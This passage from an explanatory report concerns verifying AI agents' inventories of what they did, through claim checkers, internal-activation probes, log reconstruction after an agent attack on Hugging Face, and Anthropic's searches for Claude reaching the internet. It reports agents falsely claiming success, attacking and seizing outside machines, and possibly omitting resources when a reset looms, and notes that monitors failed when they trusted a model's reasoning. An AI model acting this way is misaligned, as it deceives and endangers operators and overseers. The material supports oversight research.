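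That last figure would be lower for a mostly accurate inventory. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims. If it made errors at the same rates on a list of 50 entries with one false entry, it would raise about 1.1 false alarms on average and catch the false entry 87% of the time, so fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. The operator would still have only about two entries to look up instead of 50. Some alarms occur because FaithDetector is strict. In one case, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed, even though such an installation normally creates it.

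A more basic limit is that FaithDetector checks only the claims in a report against the trajectory. In the worked example, it could flag the dashboard, because the trajectory contains no sign that the agent built one. But when the report omits a resource, there is no claim about it to check. If the agent also wrote "this is everything I created", that would be a claim, and the access key and firewall rule in the full trajectory would contradict it. However, the trajectory would show no identifier for the disk, and only a timeout for the second database.

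Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look inside the model instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. MCAIR takes these numbers from the agent's first step, its last few steps and its final report, and joins them into one list, z. It then calculates a risk score,

risk = σ(w · z + b)

where w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The score estimates how likely it is that the report claims a success that the trajectory doesn't support.

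The researchers tested MCAIR on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, mostly using the broken-tool tasks from Guo and colleagues' study and matching tasks with working tools. MCAIR scored a randomly chosen false report higher than a randomly chosen faithful one 91% to 93% of the time, compared with about 84% for the best model judge, which read the agent's output. Part of this advantage may come from detecting failed tools rather than false reports. Every included run with working tools counted as faithful, so a probe that detected only tool failure would do fairly well.

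MCAIR can also interrupt an agent when the score is high and have it review its evidence. Under a neutral prompt, this cut false reports by Qwen3-8B from 73.6% to 16.4%. Prompting the model to be honest, which requires no access to its internals, cut them to 33.1%.

MCAIR might flag an inventory that falsely claims the agent deleted everything, but the score doesn't identify which resources remain. The researchers exclude reports that claim too little, and they state that a mismatch between a report and a trajectory isn't evidence of intentional deception. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT don't have.

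A checker that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitoring programs on its incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An operator can avoid this by giving the checker the agent's list and the provider's records, but not the agent's explanations.

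### Reconstructing what agents did

Two investigations in 2026 show how much work it takes to establish what agents did without relying on their reports. After the July attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, and matched the commands in them with records from its own platform. In a summary quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company counted about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" over five days. This is a minimum, because the company had only some of the agents' logs and could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted material.

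Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that reconstructing so many actions by hand was impractical. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents analysed the log, rebuilt the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

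Even a complete list of actions can misstate which resources exist. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed and "went nowhere". It also quotes an observation that every destructive request to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Anyone who treated the deletion requests in the log as completed deletions would therefore have listed existing resources as deleted.

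The log also didn't show who had acted. Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent, but Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the later independent investigation found about 700. If several agents share a login, an operator likewise can't tell from the provider's log which of them created a key. Giving each agent its own login solves this, as long as the agents don't pass credentials to one another.

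A security company found further evidence in two public repositories where the agents had stored files. Its sponsored post on SC Media describes 544 objects uploaded within nine hours, including a database credential with no expiry date. The company was promoting its own services, and the files cover only part of one day.

A search can miss an entire group of records, as happened when Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent's search, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a set with internet access that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had shown no sign of being incomplete, and Anthropic found the gap because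 it assembled the records again for another purpose.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but limited evidence that the new search is thorough. If a search had a 50% chance of catching each incident, it would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and more often if its designers had used those incidents to decide what to look for. The second stage also couldn't find anything the first had filtered out.

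### How to use the agent's list

If the operator has good records, she no longer needs the agent's list to find out what exists in the account. She can still use it to find places her records don't cover, such as an outside email account or a second cloud provider. The event log shows when each of the two databases was created, but she may be able to learn from the agent which one the service uses and why it opened the port. She should verify such explanations before deleting anything, for example by checking which database receives traffic.

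The list also tests the agent's honesty, provided the agent writes it before seeing any records it could copy. The fair measure is the share of resources in its context that it listed. The agent in the worked example listed five of six, or 83%, so most of the shortfall in its overall recall isn't evidence of dishonesty.

A single inventory is too small a sample to judge an agent by. Developers could run many trials in test accounts where they know every resource, and tell the agent in half the trials that a reset is coming. If agents omit a key by mistake in 30% of trials, and being told of a reset raises the omission rate to 40%, developers would need about 360 trials in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
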